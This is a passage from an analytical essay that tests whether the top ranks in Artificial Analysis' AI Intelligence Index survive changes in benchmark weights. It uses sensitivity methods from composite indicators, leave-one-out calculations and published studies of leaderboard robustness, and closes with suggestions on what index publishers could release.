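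A less rigid alternative is to run the same checks for grading errors, harness failures and saturated tests after every major launch, and to publish the findings even when the ranking looks right. Artificial Analysis would keep the freedom to react quickly, which it clearly values. This would take more work than a fixed schedule, since the company would have had to do the full review for Fable 5.1 on 1 September, even though nobody had a reason to request one after the new record of 66.

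## Testing whether a ranking survives other weights

A model leads under every possible set of weights only if it scores at least as high as every rival on every component. Decision theorists say such a model dominates the others. If a rival is better on one component, a publisher can put that rival ahead by giving the component nearly all the weight.

When Artificial Analysis launched v5.0 of its index on 27 October 2026, six models each led at least one of the nine benchmarks, so each would rank first under some choice of weights. For some models, those weights would be unreasonable. Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, against 59.1% for GPT-6 Astra in September, but finished 11 points behind Astra overall. To put it ahead of Astra, Artificial Analysis would have to raise that benchmark's weight from 10% to about 62% and shrink the others in proportion.

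Few rankings of strong models would pass such a strict test, so it is more useful to check whether the order stays the same under the weights a reasonable person might choose.

### How statisticians test country rankings

The standard methods come from indices that rank countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls weights "essentially value judgements". It accepts indices built on such judgements if the publisher is open about them and tests how much they matter. Applied to an AI index, its tests would look like this:

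1. Collect every model's component scores and check that the published weights reproduce the published totals.
2. Leave out one component at a time, scale the remaining weights up to 100% and rank the models again.
3. Multiply each weight by its own random number, scale the results back to 100% and rank again. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. In each repeat, also choose at random between defensible normalisation rules and ways of averaging.
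5. For each model, report how often it came first and the range of its ranks after discarding the lowest and highest 5%.

The fourth step matters because the choices interact. The handbook tests the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight indicators, by varying five things at once: the normalisation, the omitted indicator, the way of averaging, the weighting method and the expert who supplied the weights. Across 23 countries, the average shift from the published rank was almost three places. The five choices taken one at a time explained half of the variation in that average shift, and combinations of them explained the other half.

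The result also depends on which alternatives the tester allows. When the OECD handbook assumed that everyone had agreed on a weighted arithmetic mean, the country ranking became much more stable. Including averaging methods that no user of the index wants will make the ranking look more fragile than it is.

Normalisation had almost no effect on the country index, but it could matter more for Artificial Analysis' index because of AA-Briefcase, its Elo-rated test of office projects. Claude Opus 5.5 led Astra by at least 143 Elo points on that test. If the index mapped ratings of 1000 to 2000 onto its scale, instead of 500 to 2500, Opus 5.5's one-point lead on v5.0 would grow to about two. A change of weights that puts Astra ahead under the actual mapping might then no longer do so.

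### A reasonable range of weights

*ABAQUS* (2026), which describes an index of the digital resources available for different languages, multiplies each weight by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. A 15% weight can therefore range from 7.5% to 22.5% before rescaling.

This range seems about right for the Artificial Analysis index, judging by the publisher's own changes to the weights. Between January and October 2026, the index's category weights ranged from 18% to 34%. The publisher also halved the weight of GDP.pdf within two months of adding it, so a 50% change is reasonable to test.

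Drawing each benchmark's weight independently treats the weights of two science tests as unrelated, but a reader who cares about science would raise both. The tester should therefore draw the category weights first and then divide each one among its benchmarks.

### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

To leave a component out, subtract its contribution to the index gap and divide the rest by the remaining weight. This table starts from a lead of exactly one point for Opus 5.5 over Astra on v5.0:

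| Benchmark left out | Opus 5.5's lead over Astra, in index points |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 2.3 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 1.9 |
| HLE-Diamond | 0.7 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 0.5 |
| AA-Briefcase | at most −0.1 |

Without AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis designed itself, Astra would be level with Opus 5.5 or slightly ahead. If Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA or GDP.pdf were left out instead, Opus 5.5 would still lead by at least half a point. The effect of leaving out AA-Omniscience is unknown without both models' accuracy and hallucination rates. Rounding in the published totals could shift every row by about a point, so the table is a better guide to which benchmarks the lead depends on than to which model would win.

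Opus 5.5's lead holds up better when the weights are varied at random. If each weight is multiplied by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, a rough calculation from the five benchmarks in the table puts Astra ahead in about 3% of draws if the true gap is one point, and in about 17% if it is half a point. The random changes mostly cancel out, because a draw that gives more weight to a benchmark where Astra does well often does the same for one where Opus 5.5 does well. Within this range, the choice of weights adds less uncertainty to the gap than the choice of tasks does.

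### The smallest change that reverses the top two

People who disagree about weights have preferences that random draws don't reflect. A physicist would give more weight to science benchmarks and a software company to coding benchmarks, so a useful test is to find the smallest deliberate change in weights that reverses the order.

Moving weight from one component to another changes the gap by

$$\delta\,(d_{\text{to}} - d_{\text{from}})$$

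where *δ* is the weight moved and *d* is Opus 5.5's lead on each component. Opus 5.5 led Astra by 4 points on FrontierCode (46% to 42%) and trailed by 11 on the CritPt physics problems (61% to 72%). The difference is 15 points, so moving 10 percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to CritPt shifts the gap by 1.5 index points in Astra's favour. For a true gap of one point, moving 6.7 would produce a tie.

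Because the published totals of 58 and 57 are rounded, the true gap could be as large as two points. Moving FrontierCode's entire 15% weight shifts the gap by 2.25 points, enough to reverse even a two-point lead. The component scores are rounded too, so the true shift could be anywhere from 1.95 to 2.55 points. The ranking could therefore survive only if the true gap were between 1.95 and 2 points and the shift were no larger than the gap.

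All of this uses the 72% that Artificial Analysis reported for Astra at high effort, although the index score of 57 is for max effort. A lower score at max effort would make the order harder to reverse:

| Astra's physics score at max effort | Shift from moving 10 points of weight | Shift from moving all 15 | Weight that cancels a one-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 1.5 | 2.25 | 6.7 points |
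| 68% | 1.1 | 1.65 | 9.1 points |
| 64% | 0.7 | 1.05 | 14.3 points |

Using Astra's high-effort entry for the whole comparison wouldn't solve this, because that entry scores only 55 on the current index, according to Artificial Analysis.

Taking weight from AA-Briefcase is more effective than taking it from FrontierCode. Opus 5.5 leads on AA-Briefcase by at least 7 points on the index scale, so moving about 5.5 percentage points of weight from there to CritPt would be enough to cancel a one-point gap, if Astra's 72% holds. Another option is to change whole categories, raising Science from 25% to about 35% and shrinking the others in proportion. A weight of that size would not be unusual, since Artificial Analysis gave its Agents category 34% in June.

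Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro is much safer. Opus 5.5 is ahead on all five benchmarks in the leave-one-out table. If Artificial Analysis halved the weights of those five and raised the other weights by half, Opus 5.5's lead would fall from 12 points to about 7, assuming Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the best open-weights score on FrontierCode, 28%.

### What studies of AI leaderboards found

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed early on how much the choice of tasks matters. They ranked 55 models by their average scores on different selections of SuperGLUE's eight language tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top threes. They concluded that researchers will regard a method as the best only if it suits the tasks their field happens to have chosen.

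Dropping half the tasks is a drastic change, since it sets their weights to zero. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) tested milder changes on the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which weighted six benchmarks equally. They re-ranked its 4,576 models under 10,000 random sets of weights, then repeated this with wider and narrower variation in the weights. The middle column, derived from the distributions they used, shows the range of weights within one standard deviation of the average.

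| Variation in weights | Typical weight of one benchmark | Draws with a different leader |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 12–21% | 12% |
| Moderate | 10–23% | 19% |
| Every set of weights equally likely | 3–31% | 38% |
| Extreme | Near zero for most, with one or two dominating | 63% |

The first two rows are closer to what reasonable publishers might disagree about, and the leader changed in one draw in eight in one row and one in five in the other. The 38% is the most striking figure, and 23 different models came first in those draws, but in almost a fifth of them a single benchmark makes up more than half of the index.

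Sha and Zhao also found that two of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Removing one of them still dropped the leader to fourth and moved 1,477 models by more than 100 places, though nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten.

Kendall's τ, which measures overall agreement between two rankings, was still 0.946. It is 1 when the rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 when they agree on only half of the pairs, so 0.946 means that about 2.7% of pairs changed order. With thousands of models, many of them presumably close variants of one another, a small share of reversed pairs is enough to change which model ranks first.

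Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. The best selection of four benchmarks reproduced the full ranking with a τ of 0.943, and the worst with a τ of 0.764.

Rankings of fewer models have held up better. *FinTrace* (2026) tests how models use tools for financial tasks and ranks 13 models by the plain average of nine measures. It also recalculated the ranking after leaving out each measure in turn, after giving the group of measures graded by language models the same weight as the group calculated by a program, and after replacing the average with the median. The same three models stayed on top throughout. Kendall's τ never fell below 0.974, which means that no change reversed the order of more than one of the 78 pairs of models.

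*BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, reports a similar result. Its graders score each task on many criteria, each with a weight of 1, 3, 5 or 10. The paper also tested flatter and steeper scales, including one from 1 to 100, and tripled the weight of one category at a time. None of these changes moved a model by more than one place in the ranking.

Changing the weights can reorder the top models even when the same models stay on top. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) measures how far models change their way of speaking in response to a prompt. The same four models stayed on top under every composite rule its developers tried. But DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked first under the published weights, while Gemma-3-27B ranked first when one of the components was used alone. The paper calls the order within the top three "an artefact of the weights" and adds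 that those models' uncertainty intervals overlap heavily.

A high overall correlation can hide this kind of reshuffling. In *ABAQUS*, rankings with random weights had an average correlation of 0.989 with the default ranking of 4,559 languages. But within the most sensitive band of scores, the correlation between the equal-weight and default rankings was only 0.22. Most of the overall agreement comes from comparing languages whose scores are very far apart, as it does with general ability scores for AI models.

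The range of weights also limits what a test can show. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026), a study of how well models write logging code in different programming languages, checked its conclusions under up to 512 sets of weights, and all of them held. But every set kept the components in the same order of importance, so the test couldn't show whether the conclusions would hold under a different order.

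These studies suggest that changing the weights seldom pushes a clearly stronger model out of the top group but often reorders the models within it. The evidence is better for old leaderboards and single benchmarks than for current indices of frontier models, whose component scores are harder to obtain.

### Indices for particular professions

Sometimes no set of weights would satisfy everyone. Sha and Zhao prove a limit for an index of two benchmarks whose scores have a correlation of *ρ*. Whatever positive weights the publisher chooses, the index can't have a correlation higher than

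$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

with both. Across all 4,576 models, scores on the mathematics test MATH and the reasoning test MuSR have a correlation of about 0.5, so the limit is 0.87. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation is −0.64 and the limit falls to 0.42. In that group, an index that tries to serve people who need mathematics and people who need MuSR's kind of reasoning serves neither very well.

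One solution is to publish several indices. Artificial Analysis has six for particular fields, with weights that depend on how often each capability appears in the field's real tasks. The weights draw on a taxonomy of work activities similar to O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. This table compares four of these indices with the Intelligence Index:

| Component | Intelligence Index v5.0.1 | Legal | Strategy & Ops | Engineering | Economics |
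|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 25% | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| AA-Omniscience, knowledge | 10% | 30% | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | 15% | 5% | – | – |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 15% | – | 20% | 25% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 5% | 35% | – | – |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 10% | 5% | – | 15% |
| The four coding and science benchmarks | 50% | – | – | 35% | – |

The other two indices cover finance and healthcare. Only Engineering includes the coding and science benchmarks that make up half of the Intelligence Index. Leaving those benchmarks out would greatly affect how Opus 5.5 and Astra compare, because Astra's known leads are all in science. Opus 5.5's leads on AA-Briefcase and HLE-Diamond are worth about 1.5 points on the Intelligence Index and at least 3.1 with the Economics weights.

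The six indices also test whether a ranking survives other weights. Claude Fable 5 led all six when they came out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. This is good evidence that its lead didn't depend on one set of weights, though the indices share most of their benchmarks and so would share any flaws in them. Below the top tier, the order changed from one field to another. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weights model in five indices, but DeepSeek V4 Pro beat it in Strategy & Ops.

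Weights chosen for a specific purpose are less arbitrary than weights for intelligence "in general", which nobody can check. A law firm, for example, can compare the legal weights with its own work and say that they are wrong. Choosing weights for a purpose still involves several judgements.

A task's frequency may differ from its importance. A doctor may rarely face a dangerous drug interaction, but a mistake there can matter more than a hundred well-written letters. Frequency also can't guide the weight of non-hallucination, because avoiding invented facts isn't a separate work activity. Non-hallucination gets 15% in Finance and Legal but nothing in Economics or Engineering. I see no reason to penalize a model for inventing a figure when an accountant uses it but not when an economist does.

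A ranking also depends on which benchmark represents each activity. The healthcare index uses AutomationBench-AA for patient support, with a 15% weight. Artificial Analysis lists that benchmark's domains as finance, HR, marketing, operations, sales and customer support, none of which is medical. The same index uses AA-Briefcase for pharmacy workflows, although that benchmark's tasks come from four simulated business projects. So even if a hospital agreed with every weight, the index could still rank models by how well they do office work.

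These indices therefore replace some arbitrary choices about weights with arbitrary choices about which tests match which jobs. This is still an improvement for buyers, who can more easily judge whether a test resembles their work than whether science deserves a 25% weight.

### What a publisher should release

Readers need one downloadable table that lists every model's component scores to at least one decimal place, with the effort setting and index version stated. Currently, anyone comparing Opus 5.5 and Astra has to combine launch announcements with later leaderboards.

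The table should contain the exact values used to calculate the index, including the frozen AA-Briefcase ratings. Without those ratings, readers may not be able to reproduce the official total from the category scores in Raschka's gallery. Keeping the tables for old versions online would also help.

Artificial Analysis already publishes its weights and normalisation rules, so it could run these tests with little extra work. Next to each model's score, it could show how often the model comes first under random weights and the range of ranks it receives. For the top two models, it could also show the smallest change in weights that would reverse their order. A page where readers can set their own weights would be useful too, but most visitors will only look at the default ranking.

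The publisher of a private benchmark could release each model's result on every task under an anonymous task number, without revealing the questions. Readers could then vary the weights and the selection of tasks together to see how much of a lead depends on either.
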